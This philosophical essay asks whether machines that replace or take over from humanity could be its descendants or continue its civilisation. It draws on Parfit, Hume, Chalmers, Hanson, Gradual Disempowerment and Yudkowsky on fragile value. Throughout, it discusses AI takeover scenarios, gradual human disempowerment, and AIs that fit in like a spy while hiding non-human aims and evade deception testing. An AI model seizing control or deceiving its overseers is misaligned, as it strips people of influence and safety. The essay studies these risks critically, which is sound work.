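If change came fifty times faster than it does now, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do at the present rate. People might then find their own grandchildren as foreign as we would find people who lived in England a thousand years ago.

Hanson then asks how this differs from the most dramatic AI scenario, in which a single system suddenly improves itself, conquers everything and kills us all. He lists three differences: we would make these descendants from metal and mathematics rather than through sex and parenting, the change would be much faster, and a single AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the material can matter much. A commenter remarked that the list seems to leave out the death of all humans, which also seems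 important. Hanson answers in a note added to the post that human descendants might also kill earlier generations, and that we should ask how sure we are that they wouldn't.

Hanson's argument establishes its stated conclusion, but that conclusion is only that we shouldn't object to successors merely because their values are strange. It doesn't answer any other objection. To show that AI successors would be no worse than distant human ones, Hanson would also need to show that the two don't differ in any other way that matters.

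One can also accept the comparison and draw the opposite lesson. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supposes for the sake of argument that human values will drift until our descendants care about nothing we could recognize as worthwhile, even on full reflection. Anyone who wants the future to be valuable should then worry about those humans as well as AIs, and perhaps try to influence what they will value. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not stop us from turning out differently from them. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature would be glad of the process that produced it, even one that wanted only to maximize suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies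 that such reasoning had much to do with how values changed, so he can't use it to explain why the Greeks should be glad.

Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what later people value, and he thinks Hanson is right to notice a tension here. That seems fair, since most people don't want their great-grandchildren to be copies of themselves but would care if those descendants tortured others for fun.

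Other replies to Hanson deny that strangeness is the only difference, and one is that the change would be faster. Hanson answers that culture can change quickly without AI, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter more than how much the relevant creatures experience. But it might matter more if Minsky's mind-children think a million times faster than we do. A hundred years of their experience would then take less than an hour of ours. They could debate what to value for several generations, and their makers might miss all of it. Slower change would at least give the older generation a chance to argue back, though whether it would also preserve identity is a separate question.

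Another reply, that each human generation shapes the next and usually comes to accept it, depends on that chance to argue back. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay sympathetic to digital successors, compares humanity to immigrants who came through Ellis Island and left their old cultures behind to give their children a better life. It argues that the strangeness of the future has never stopped people from identifying with the next generation. But those immigrants chose to go and brought up their children, and we would not say they had accepted a strange future if officials had taken the children away at the dock.

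Moravec seems to have thought that consumers would give the necessary consent through their purchases. In a 1995 interview with Wired, excerpted by Elon University, he said that progress is inflicted on people as natural evolution is, but also that the free market would give them a choice. They could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, and later one that claims to be conscious. But buying such a robot does not seem to amount to agreeing that its successors should have the Earth, and people who never bought one would live in the same future as those who did.

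A weakness of this reply is that children remain their parents' children even when their parents disown them. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* also argues that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, yet we still consider ourselves their descendants. Consent matters a great deal to whether a transfer of power wrongs the people who lose it, but it seems to matter less to whether those who gain it are their descendants.

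The strongest reply to Hanson's argument is that human descendants would still have human minds. Hanson says that people gave him this answer but could explain little about why such descendants should share more of our values. One explanation is that every culture anthropologists have studied belonged to people with roughly the same brain, who began life as helpless infants, wanted others' approval and grieved when somebody died. We can still understand Achilles' grief for Patroclus, although we would object to much of his conduct. The first two steps of Hanson's argument therefore show how far culture can change minds like ours, but not what it can do with a mind that lacks these shared traits.

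Hanson could reply that with enough time and genetic engineering the starting points will change too. This is a good reply if it concerns people 100,000 years from now, after slow change. Anyone who relies on our shared mental make-up must then regard its gradual disappearance as a loss, even if each generation loves the next. But the reply does not support the claim that machines built in this century would be as close to us as our grandchildren.

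### Machines trained on human writing

Moravec and Minsky could only predict that machines would inherit our culture. Moravec thought robots would acquire minds roughly in the order that animals did, beginning with reptile-like vision and movement and reaching human-level reasoning by about 2040. Developers of language models instead started with our writing. As Arena describes it, they train these models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from textbooks, novels, Wikipedia and people's stray remarks online. The essay concludes that superintelligent AIs built this way would not be alien minds, because they would have grown from nearly everything people have written down.

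We can imagine two very different machines that kill us. One learns from human culture, goes on learning, and fills the galaxy with minds that care about each other and enjoy their lives. The other converts the galaxy into paperclips. We can believe both committed an atrocity and still consider the first a successor species whose history begins in ours, and the second only an accident we caused. "Killed by AI" describes both, so we can't tell from the phrase how much of the human story would be left.

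In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread on the EA Forum, Barnett writes that even unaligned AIs, which do not share our aims, will probably be conscious and have human social and moral concepts. He would be happy to give them some control over the future, as he would with human children who did not share his exact values. His comparison depends on whether AIs would live by these concepts or only understand them. A child who rejects her parents' politics usually still wants to be treated fairly, whereas a machine might understand fairness perfectly without caring about it.

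We can't treat training as inheritance, because a machine can learn about human values without sharing them. To predict what a person would write next, it has to learn a great deal about love, shame and ambition, but it does not have to love anyone, just as a con man can write an excellent love letter without being in love. Human writing also records very different aims, including those in nurses' diaries and murderers' memoirs, so we can't tell which aims a machine has just from knowing that it learned from us.

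Developers not only feed text to a model but also reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others, which is closer to an upbringing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that this still would not determine a system's goals. Evolution "trained" humans to seek nourishment and to reproduce, but we invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They expect a powerful AI to develop equally unpredictable substitutes for whatever its makers intended. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants who change through training or selection, and he thinks past training probably tells us something about later aims. He also suggests that people might have a long time to observe AIs and reward the behaviour they like.

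In a comment under the repost of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that our taste for sweeteners was predictable, because evolution gave us crude detectors for useful things and it is easy to make something new that sets them off. Engineers might therefore predict similar failures in AI systems and prevent them. Erich Grunewald replied that this may work for ice cream but not for poetry, monasticism or chess. Grunewald's examples seem more relevant here, because we would want a successor to inherit such things. If nobody could have foreseen them from the process that made us, it will be difficult to foresee whether our machines will keep them.

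Such machines could still have human aims, but their fluency is poor evidence either way. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson expects companies to design AIs that think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs, and to test them for deception in unusual situations. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have values like ours. A spy can fit into an office without sharing its aims. Testing helps, but nobody can safely test how the machines would act once they controlled the future and no longer needed our approval, which is the situation we care about most.

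### Which cases pass

The table applies the four relations to the seven cases, again assuming that people built all the machines. The last row is about the surviving people, not the machines that rule them.

| Case | We caused them | We made them like us | We brought them up | They inherited our culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supernova | Nobody is left | Nobody is left | Nobody is left | Nobody is left |
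| Unfeeling machines | Yes | In behaviour, perhaps | Only if training counts | Our knowledge, perhaps |
| Strangers | Yes | No | No | At most as a conqueror does |
| Heirs | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Uploads | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the copying | Yes |
| Slow change | Yes | Only one generation at a time | Only one generation at a time | Perhaps very little |
| A surviving minority | Yes | Yes, by birth | Yes | Yes, if the machines allow it |

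The strangers give premise 2 its best support, since the only test they pass is one the paperclip machine also passes. The uploads are its clearest counterexample, unless we require descendants to be born. The unfeeling machines are a hard case for every view. If they learned from our libraries and went on doing mathematics, they might continue part of our tradition without enjoying any of it. We could call them descendants of a sort and still doubt that their existence had any value.

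Judged by upbringing and culture, the machine heirs have a stronger claim to be our descendants than people born after a long period of gradual change, whom none of us will have taught and who may never have heard of us. Someone who accepts those people as our descendants but rejects the machines must think that birth, or a living body, makes the difference. They would then have to explain why birth matters so much here when it matters so little in the case of an adopted child.

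## Whether a civilisation can survive a complete change of members

Even if machines could be our descendants, they might not continue our civilisation. Many people alive today descend from citizens of the western Roman Empire, but the empire still ended. A civilisation can also outlive all its current members. Almost everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years, and hardly anyone expects human civilisation to end for that reason. Its survival must depend on something other than those particular people, and we need to know whether machines could keep it going too.

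The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), asked a similar question about a single person, whose thoughts and feelings constantly change. He compared the soul to a republic. Ties of government and subordination unite its members, who give rise to new members who continue the republic. It can change its laws and constitution as well as its people and remain the same republic, because a chain of causes connects its early years to its later ones. Hume used the republic to explain the person, presumably because he expected readers to find the republic less puzzling.

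He also thought that, strictly speaking, nothing that changes stays the same. We call it the same because our minds pass easily from one stage to the next. Slow changes make this easier, and so does a common purpose, which is why we think a ship is the same ship after many repairs. It also helps if we expect the change, as we do with the water in a river. In one of his examples, a brick church falls into ruin and the parish rebuilds it in stone, to a modern design. People call it the same church, although the two buildings have nothing in common except their relation to the parishioners.

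The example becomes harder to judge if the parishioners have died out too. Suppose strangers find the ruin and build a church there because the ground is flat. We would have no reason to call it the same church. But if they found the parish records, learned the hymns and held services on the old feast days, we might hesitate to call it a different one.

### The club that lapsed

Parfit (1984) took up Hume's comparison in *Reasons and Persons*. He thought most of us are already "Reductionists" about nations, meaning we think a nation's existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. On this view, France exists, but not as something separate from its citizens and its land.

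Parfit gave the example of a club that meets regularly for several years and then stops. Some years later, a few of its members form a club with the same name and the same rules. Have they revived the old club, or started a new one exactly like it? Suppose the old club had no rule about how members could reconvene, no law settles the question, and the members wouldn't know what to say either. Parfit argued that "This is the same club" would then be neither true nor false, even though we would know everything there was to know about who met, when, and under what rules. He called such a question empty, because the two answers describe the same events and we can choose between them without learning anything new.

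We may still need to decide, for practical reasons, whether a civilisation is the same one. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia kept its seat at the United Nations as the same member under a new name. When Yugoslavia broke up, Serbia and Montenegro also claimed to be the old state, but the UN refused to accept this, and the country eventually joined as a new member. A historian could know everything about both break-ups and still not find a fact that made Russia the old state and Serbia and Montenegro a new one, so other governments had to decide.

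Parfit's larger aim was to persuade readers that questions about their own survival can be empty in the same way, which many people find incredible. We can accept what he says about clubs and nations without accepting that. If a woman wonders whether she will wake up after an operation, it seems there must be a yes or no answer. A civilisation has no single mind that might or might not wake up, so there is much less reason to insist that one answer must be right.

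### A relation for civilisations

If the question of identity can be empty, it may be better to ask which connections hold between earlier and later stages, and how strong they are. Parfit thought that what matters for persons is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity, or both, which he called Relation R. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief. It comes in degrees, and he called it strong if there are at least half as many links over any day as hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. You probably remember very little of what you did on a particular day twenty years ago, but you are continuous with the person you were then because strong connections run from each day to the next.

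Parfit did not construct a version of this relation for civilisations, but we can construct one ourselves. Five kinds of direct link seem to matter most:

- Some members of the earlier civilisation still belong to the later one.
- Officials in the later civilisation received their posts from earlier officials, under rules that both accepted.
- People or machines in the later civilisation speak languages they learned from earlier speakers.
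- They carry on projects because earlier members began them.
- They know what earlier members did, from those members themselves or from records.

We can call two stages of a civilisation strongly connected if they have at least half as many links as one human generation normally has with the next. Nobody could count the links exactly, and the cut-off is as arbitrary as Parfit's. Continuity is again an overlapping chain of strong connections. England today shares no members with the England of 1400, and most English people today could not follow a conversation from that year. But the two are continuous because each generation was strongly connected to the one before it.

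For persons, Parfit thought that it did not matter what caused the links. This may seem too generous for civilisations, since links made through an archive would count as much as those made through parents and teachers. Scholars can now read Sumerian after well over a thousand years in which nobody could, but they have not brought Sumerian civilisation back. We can explain this without a rule about causes. The scholars have only one of the five links to the Sumerians, and a weak one, which is not enough. They know something of what the Sumerians did, but they hold no Sumerian offices and have not taken up Sumerian projects.

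### The same society by two routes

Imagine a society made up entirely of machines. They speak English, Hindi and Chinese, sit in courts and parliaments, and look after our libraries. This society could come about in two ways.

In the hundred-year handover, a version of the heirs, people agree to have no more children, and machines take over the places that people leave. Each year they take 1 per cent of the original places, including the same share of public offices. The first year's machines join a society in which people still hold 99 per cent of the places. After fifty years people hold half of them, and the last person leaves at the end of the century. If the machines don't wear out, they will by then have lived and worked beside people for about fifty years on average.

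In the one-week replacement, machines take everyone's place without anyone's consent, and no people remain. The machines' designers built them so that their society matches the one at the end of the handover in every detail, including what each machine seems to remember.

| Link | Hundred-year handover | One-week replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Until the last year, people and machines belong to the same society | Nobody from the old society belongs to the new one |
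| Institutions | People train and appoint the machines that follow them | Machines sit in the same offices, but nobody appointed them |
| Languages | Machines learn by talking with people, who pick up new words from them | Machines learned from recordings |
| Projects | People explain unfinished work and watch the machines continue it | Machines may finish the work from notes and plans |
| Memory | Machines remember people they knew, and have our records | Machines have our records, and false memories of people they never met |

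The false memories show how different the histories are, even though the results match. A machine at the end of the handover may remember the judge who trained it. Its double in the other history has the same impression, but no judge trained it. The double doesn't remember a judge in the ordinary sense that Parfit sets out, which requires that you had the experience and that it caused your present impression.

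Some links between people and machines survive the week. The machines speak languages that people made, and they can read our books and finish our bridges. An archive can preserve links like these. Links that need people and machines to be present at the same time, such as teaching, correcting, arguing and appointing, are lost.

Hume might suspect that we prefer the gradual handover only because slow changes are easier for the imagination to follow. To test this, suppose machines empty and occupy one walled district each year, and nobody inside ever speaks to anyone outside. This also takes a century, but it leaves roughly the same links as a change completed in a week. Slowness seems to matter mainly because it gives people and machines time to deal with each other. Machines that had spent thirty years growing up among people could take over every remaining office in a single week, after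 a lawful vote, and most of the links would hold. A society can make rules for such a transfer, like the club with a rule for reconvening.

The two histories also differ in consent, which affects continuity as well as whether anyone is wronged. An institution continues when an official hands over a post under accepted rules, but not when an invader seizes the post. Other kinds of continuity can survive the use of force. The Normans took most of the land and high offices in England within about twenty years of 1066, yet we still speak of the history of England as one history. They did, however, leave most of the population in place and eventually came to speak its language.

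This matters for premise 2 of the supernova claim, that machines which took over would not stand in the right relation to us. A takeover by definition lacks human consent, so the handover, as described, is not a takeover and cannot refute the premise. But the lack of consent directly breaks only one of the five kinds of link, so a defender of the premise has to explain why the others would break too. That is easy to explain for the strangers, who never learned anything from us that they cared to continue, but much harder for machines that grew up among us and then seized power.

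People may also lose the power to withdraw their consent to the handover. After fifty years machines hold half the places, and from then on they can outvote people. If the remaining people change their minds in the sixtieth year, they cannot stop the handover by voting unless the original agreement gave them a veto.

### Can a gradual change end a civilisation?

A civilisation can end gradually. Suppose machines replace 1 per cent of our civilisation's members each year for a hundred years, and each year's machines drop a few more of our laws, languages and projects, until the last of them only make paperclips. Our civilisation would certainly be over, even though no single year would have ended it. So a defender of the handover can't show that human civilisation would survive the whole change just by arguing that it would survive each year's 1 per cent.

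Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Parfit observed that this doesn't trouble us much, because we know that "heap" is vague. If we need a boundary, we can decide that ten grains make a heap and nine don't. But most people don't believe that their own survival is vague in this way, or that we could settle it by choosing a boundary.

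His Combined Spectrum is meant to change their minds. It is a range of possible operations on one person. In the first, surgeons do nothing. In the next, they replace a few cells of his brain and body with different cells, so that he wakes up with a few apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and one of her traits. Further along they replace more cells, and he wakes up with less of himself and more of Garbo. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and make a replica of Garbo, as she was at 30, out of new matter. There are three things we could say about the whole range:

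1. The person who wakes up is the original person in every case. This is clearly false of the last case.
2. There is a sharp line somewhere, so that replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Nobody could ever find this line. Asking the person who wakes up wouldn't help, since who someone is does not depend on who he thinks he is.
3. In some of the middle cases, the question whether he survives has no answer.

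Parfit thought the third was the least implausible. People who think they have souls, or that survival must be all or nothing, may still prefer the sharp line for persons, but few people would want one for civilisations. We can imagine a range of possible weeks. In the first, nothing changes. In the next, machines with an alien language and alien aims replace 1 per cent of our members, offices, projects and records, and so on until the last, in which they replace everything. It would be strange to think that human civilisation survives if they replace 46 per cent but not if they replace 47. We could draw a line there for convenience, but as Parfit says of persons, an arbitrary line can't justify treating the cases on either side of it very differently.

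The spectrum is a set of alternatives, and both connectedness and continuity decline towards its far end. The handover is a series of stages, so each stage can be strongly connected to the one before while direct connections to the beginning fade. Many immigrant families lose a language this way. The grandparents speak only the old language, the parents speak both it and English, and the children understand it but answer in English. A generation later, nobody can read the old family letters. Nobody could say on what day the family lost the language, and it has remained the same family throughout.

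So a gradual change can end something even when there is continuity throughout. Parfit thought connectedness and continuity were both part of what matters, but that connectedness was more important. If the same is true of civilisations, the machines at the end of the handover are in a better position than the people at the end of slow change. Both are continuous with us, but only the machines have direct links to us, which also gave the heirs the stronger claim to be our descendants.

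A supernova, by contrast, would leave nothing for our civilisation to be linked to. If what matters comes in degrees, most machine futures fall somewhere between ordinary survival and the supernova, and "no better than a supernova" describes only those in which the links count for nothing. A defender of the supernova claim could reply that only links between humans count, or only links between beings that can feel. That would need a separate argument, because the idea of a continuing civilisation implies neither restriction.

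### Uploads

If everyone's minds were copied onto computers, it would be unclear whether the members of our civilisation had changed. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) asks separately whether such a copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

Chalmers considers whether consciousness would survive a gradual upload. He imagines tiny devices that attach to neurons one at a time, learn how each behaves, and take its place. If each device does exactly what the neuron did, the person goes on behaving as before. Chalmers finds it implausible that replacing one tiny component would suddenly switch consciousness off, or that consciousness would fade while the person swore that nothing had changed, even as she lost most of what she saw and felt. He concludes that it would probably stay. Biological theorists, who think that only living tissue can be conscious,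 would not accept this. The argument also assumes that a computer can duplicate everything relevant that a neuron does, which he acknowledges is a substantive claim.

He gives an argument on each side of the question of identity. The argument against survival starts with a scanner that copies a man called Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, one biological and one digital, and it's natural to think that the biological one is Dave and the digital one is a copy. If the digital one isn't Dave while the original lives, it's hard to see how destroying the original could make him Dave. Destructive uploading, which destroys the brain, would then be death.

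In favour of survival, suppose that circuits doing exactly the same job replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months:

1. After each month, he is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every month, then the wholly artificial Dave at the end is the original Dave.
3. The artificial Dave is therefore the original Dave.

Chalmers notes that this argument also has the form of a sorites, and one could reply that Dave survives less and less. But our bodies replace much of their matter over the years, and we don't usually think that this slowly kills us. Chalmers then argues that if Dave survives an upload that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds, and it isn't obvious why an instant upload should be different. A pessimist can answer that Dave's survival depends on the intermediate stages, just as a ship survives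 the gradual replacement of its planks but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

Chalmers does not claim to know which side is right, but he is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. Philosophers are divided about a similar case, in which a machine destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that this would be survival, and 31 per cent that it would be death.

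Whether the pessimists are right matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to upload, but much less to whether our civilisation would continue. Suppose they are right and everyone undergoes destructive uploading in one week. Every member of our civilisation dies, including those who expected to wake up as uploads. But the uploads speak our languages, return to the same jobs and continue the work where it was left off. Their memories of working together come, through the scanner, from things that really happened, unlike the false memories of the machines in the one-week replacement. Four of the five kinds of link survive almost intact. Our civilisation would have outlived all its members within a week, as it normally does within a century.

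If the optimists are right that people survive being uploaded, even the members are the same. Whether or not they are right, uploads begin with closer links to our civilisation than any of the other machines do. But they could lose those links, since uploads that redesigned their minds every year might soon have little in common with the people they came from.

### People who no longer direct anything

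Chalmers hoped that uploading would let people keep up with superintelligent machines. He listed four possibilities for humans: we could die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or join them by becoming superintelligent ourselves. The surviving minority live apart or as inferiors, while machines decide everything important.

Parfit's example of a club suggests that a civilisation could end without anyone dying. In the years between the last of the old meetings and the first of the new ones, the members were alive and may have been happy. But the club existed only through their meetings under its rules, and in those years they held none. If a civilisation consists in people running their common affairs, it too could lapse when they stop doing so.

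Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this might happen without a sudden seizure of power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, people would lose their wages and much of their influence as buyers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a voice. Companies that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to those that didn't, and the winners could use their wealth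 to shape laws and public opinion.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might stay rich, perhaps through shares or a universal income, but almost all economic activity would serve purposes that meant nothing to them. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because machines could outbid them for land and energy.

This account makes the comparison with peasants, serfs and slaves less reassuring. They had no say in how they were ruled, but their rulers depended on their work, so they could sometimes slow down, run away or revolt. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. Hume spoke of "reciprocal ties" between the members of a commonwealth, and even a cruel society had some such ties. The machines in our case would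 not need the human minority, so people would have only what the machines chose to give them.

Still, the minority would probably direct some things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A group can lose this kind of control at one level and keep it at another. The minority might have no say in what happens to the solar system but still plan their own weddings, schools and harvests. Poles had no independent state between 1795 and 1918, and three empires made the largest decisions about their lives. They went on speaking, writing and worshipping in Polish, and few people would say that Polish civilisation had ended. The minority's position would be more like the club's if machines also taught their children, wrote their songs and settled their quarrels.

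A civilisation can depend on what people do without any person or committee being in charge of it. Nobody has ever steered civilisation as a whole, but farmers, voters, inventors and parents set goals of their own and often reached them, and together they made the world what it was. Humanity therefore has influence to lose, even though one could object that it has nothing to lose because it has never controlled its future. Chin and colleagues mention an argument of this kind.

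We could also lose control without machines gaining it. Chin and colleagues argue that AI could disrupt the systems people rely on, or leave a group unable to agree on any goals. In either case, there would be no successor to compare with ourselves.

When machines do take over, the links are divided between them and the people. The people remain the civilisation's members and probably keep its languages, while the machines inherit its offices and large projects. Relation R can hold between one person and two later people, although one person cannot be identical with two. A civilisation can divide in the same way, as when colonists leave and both groups carry on what they once shared. We might therefore say that human civilisation continues partly among the people and partly in institutions that machines run, though neither part has everything the civilisation had before.

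Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would take this course. He says that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar forecasts include feedback that would worsen the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back, so the result may be open conflict instead of a smooth decline. He draws on a history of warfare for the idea that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them. Kulveit and colleagues had already accepted that people might notice what was happening, but they argue that coordinating to stop it would be hard, since losing influence in one area weakens people's ability to defend themselves in another.

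History supports Jedlička on the likelihood of resistance. But strikes and boycotts have worked largely because employers and governments needed the people who took part. If so, resistance has its best chance early, while the machines still depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible. If they are wrong, and people began to run their own affairs again after directing nothing for five hundred years, whether they had revived the old civilisation or founded a new one might be an empty question.

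## What a future without humans could be worth

The machines' existence might be good even if nothing they do would continue human civilisation. Premise 3 of the supernova claim, that such a future offers humanity no more than a supernova would, would then be false in one of its senses.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes a prevailing approach to catastrophic risk that tries to avoid futures worth roughly zero, including both human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that focusing only on avoiding such futures would make sense if every likely future were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but argues against this exclusive focus. A machine future could fall between these extremes, so we need to look at what it would contain.

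### Two stories

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines two ways AI could take over the galaxy. In the optimistic one, AIs are much like people, only smarter. They live peacefully with us, some people merge with them, and the AIs and cyborgs eventually set off for the stars. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they preferred sexbots to real relationships. The travellers remember us fondly. They make art, although we might understand it no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. They also argue about philosophy and politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past.

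In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximizer kills everyone and turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. Neither the machine nor any part of it is conscious. It makes no art and does only the science that helps it make paperclips. It also destroys every record of human history, because the records contain atoms it can use.

Alexander expects something between the two stories, which he could call catastrophic or basically fine depending on what it took from each. The stories differ in many ways, so it helps to change one thing at a time. If we remove only consciousness from the optimistic story, we get something like Torres's world of scientists and poets who experience nothing, which seems hardly better than the paperclips. If we add only consciousness to the pessimistic story, the machine feels slight satisfaction at each paperclip. This may be an improvement, but few people would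 gladly give up a galaxy for it. If we then divide the machine into billions of individuals, let them make friends, and give them interests besides paperclips, we have most of the optimistic story again. Consciousness seems to matter mainly because so many other good things depend on it.

How the machines come to power is a separate question from what their future would be worth. Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced aliens, presumably conscious and with their own hopes, coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. He would want us to defeat them because they would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property. That is a good reason to resist them even if their art is beautiful, but it doesn't make the art worthless once we are gone.

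### Whether anyone would be there

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no conscious beings. He called it a "Disneyland without children". Alexander thinks that if consciousness disappeared permanently, everything of value might be lost. The usual reason for this view is that good things have to be good for somebody.

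Soares is less sure, and finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of evolved aliens to an empty one, even if the aliens felt nothing. The aliens might have an amazing history and be fascinating to talk to. But people are still around in his example, and he suggests that much of the value of alien civilisations might come from their dealings with ours. If a takeover killed everyone, nobody would be left to take an interest in the machines.

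Some utilitarians judge outcomes by whether beings get what they want. Barnett points out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that on this view it shouldn't matter much whether those beings are conscious. An unconscious paperclip maximizer might then improve the world by making paperclips. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an EA Forum post, tests a similar idea by imagining an electrical switch whose two positions are labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Hardly anyone would care which way the switch pointed. A machine that plans for centuries is far more complicated, but if it feels nothing, it is hard to see why complexity alone should make its successes good for it.

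Barnett thinks that sophisticated AIs would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different animals, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. He adds that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way. According to global workspace theory, for example, we are conscious of whatever information the brain makes available to all its parts at once.

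Soares, by contrast, is 90 per cent confident that if we produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, fewer than 1 per cent of them would be conscious. He warns against inferring too much from behaviour, using sneezing as an example. Suppose it were morally important that people silently say "I sneezed" to themselves after every sneeze. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as we do, but we couldn't conclude that they say anything to themselves afterwards. Similarly, a machine might solve problems as we do without having whatever else happens in us when we solve them.

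The octopus is some evidence for Barnett's view, but like us, octopuses have neurons, bodies to protect and a long history of natural selection. Barnett replies that AIs trained to cope with complex physical environments would face much the same pressures as animals. That may be true of robots, but it is less convincing for a system that has never had a body.

Merging with the machines might keep consciousness going, but Alexander doubts that it would happen by default. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines playing alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. If the same happened in other fields, merged minds would soon fall behind pure machines.

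### What their lives would be like

Conscious machines might be happy, miserable or neither. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* takes the last possibility seriously because its author values the experiences of other beings only as far as they resemble human experience. A commenter objected that a species without friendship, humour or tasty food could wrongly dismiss our lives by the same standard. The objection seems right, but we still need some way to recognize unfamiliar pleasures. We can guess that a rat enjoys having certain parts of its brain stimulated, because it comes back for more and its brain resembles ours, but the same behaviour in a machine shows only that it has a goal.

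A conscious being's goals don't have to be admirable for it to live well. Barnett compares an AI that wants to make a paperclip with a person who wants a luxury wristwatch. Neither desire seems worthier than the other, but fulfilling either one could bring real satisfaction. A civilisation devoted to making paperclips would be ridiculous, but its people could still find their work satisfying.

Alexander would more readily accept AIs as our successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of the same model, but he isn't sure whether a society of them would resemble a nation or a hive mind. The distinction matters partly because friendship, generosity and argument need at least two minds. A single mind the size of a galaxy might have a rich inner life, but it would have none of these. It is also unclear how to count copies. If a billion identical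 minds spend the same pleasant afternoon, that may count as a billion good afternoons or only one. An enormous machine population could therefore be worth much less than its size suggests.

The worth of a future without humans also depends on what the machines would do. Alexander points out that even a paperclip maximizer will study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips. Art may come mostly from showing off to others, and music seems to be a by-product of how human brains work, so an AI built solely to pursue one goal might have neither. Many people live well without music or without philosophy, so neither can be essential to a good life. But a future that lost all such activities would have very little of value left.

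### Why Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile

Yudkowsky thinks that losing a single thing could ruin the future. Suppose value has ten equal parts. If the parts are added, a future that lacks one of them keeps nine-tenths of the value, but if they are multiplied, it keeps nothing, however well it does on the other nine. Yudkowsky does not put it in these terms, but he thinks several human values, though not all, work like parts that are multiplied.

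He gives boredom as an example. An AI that had every human value except boredom might search for the most exciting moment a mind could have, then fill the stars with civilisations that repeat it over and over. Each repetition might even feel new to the people in it. An AI with every human value except concern for experience might make genuine discoveries across the universe, with nobody there to enjoy them.

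*Losing the Future*, the online supplement published by If Anyone Builds It, explains why nothing would protect these values. Together with Yudkowsky's claim, it gives an argument like this:

1. A good future needs several things at once, such as consciousness, variety and care for others.
2. Without some of these, the future loses most or all of its value.
3. A feature of human minds will be common in the distant future only if it is the best means to some goal or if something wants it for its own sake.
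4. For most goals, these features are not the best means.
5. An AI will not want all of them for their own sake unless it has inherited human values in detail.
6. A future controlled by an AI without that inheritance will therefore probably be worth very little.

In support of step 4, the supplement notes that our neurons are not the fastest possible computers and that our blood does not carry as much oxygen as any blood could. It also mentions AI enthusiasts of the 2000s who insisted that the only realistic way to build a thinking machine was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, but engineers found other ways. An AI that started out conscious might even remove its own consciousness if consciousness did not serve its goals and the AI did not value it for its own sake. As a guess, the supplement puts the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less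 than 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still, though it describes these numbers as made up.

Critics have questioned whether boredom is a good example. New information is useful for almost any goal, so an intelligent machine should keep looking for it even if it never feels bored. Some add that competition would keep changing the environment, so machines would never run out of things to learn. But a machine could explore until it found the best design and then build nothing else. If it controlled everything, it would also have no competitors to change its environment.

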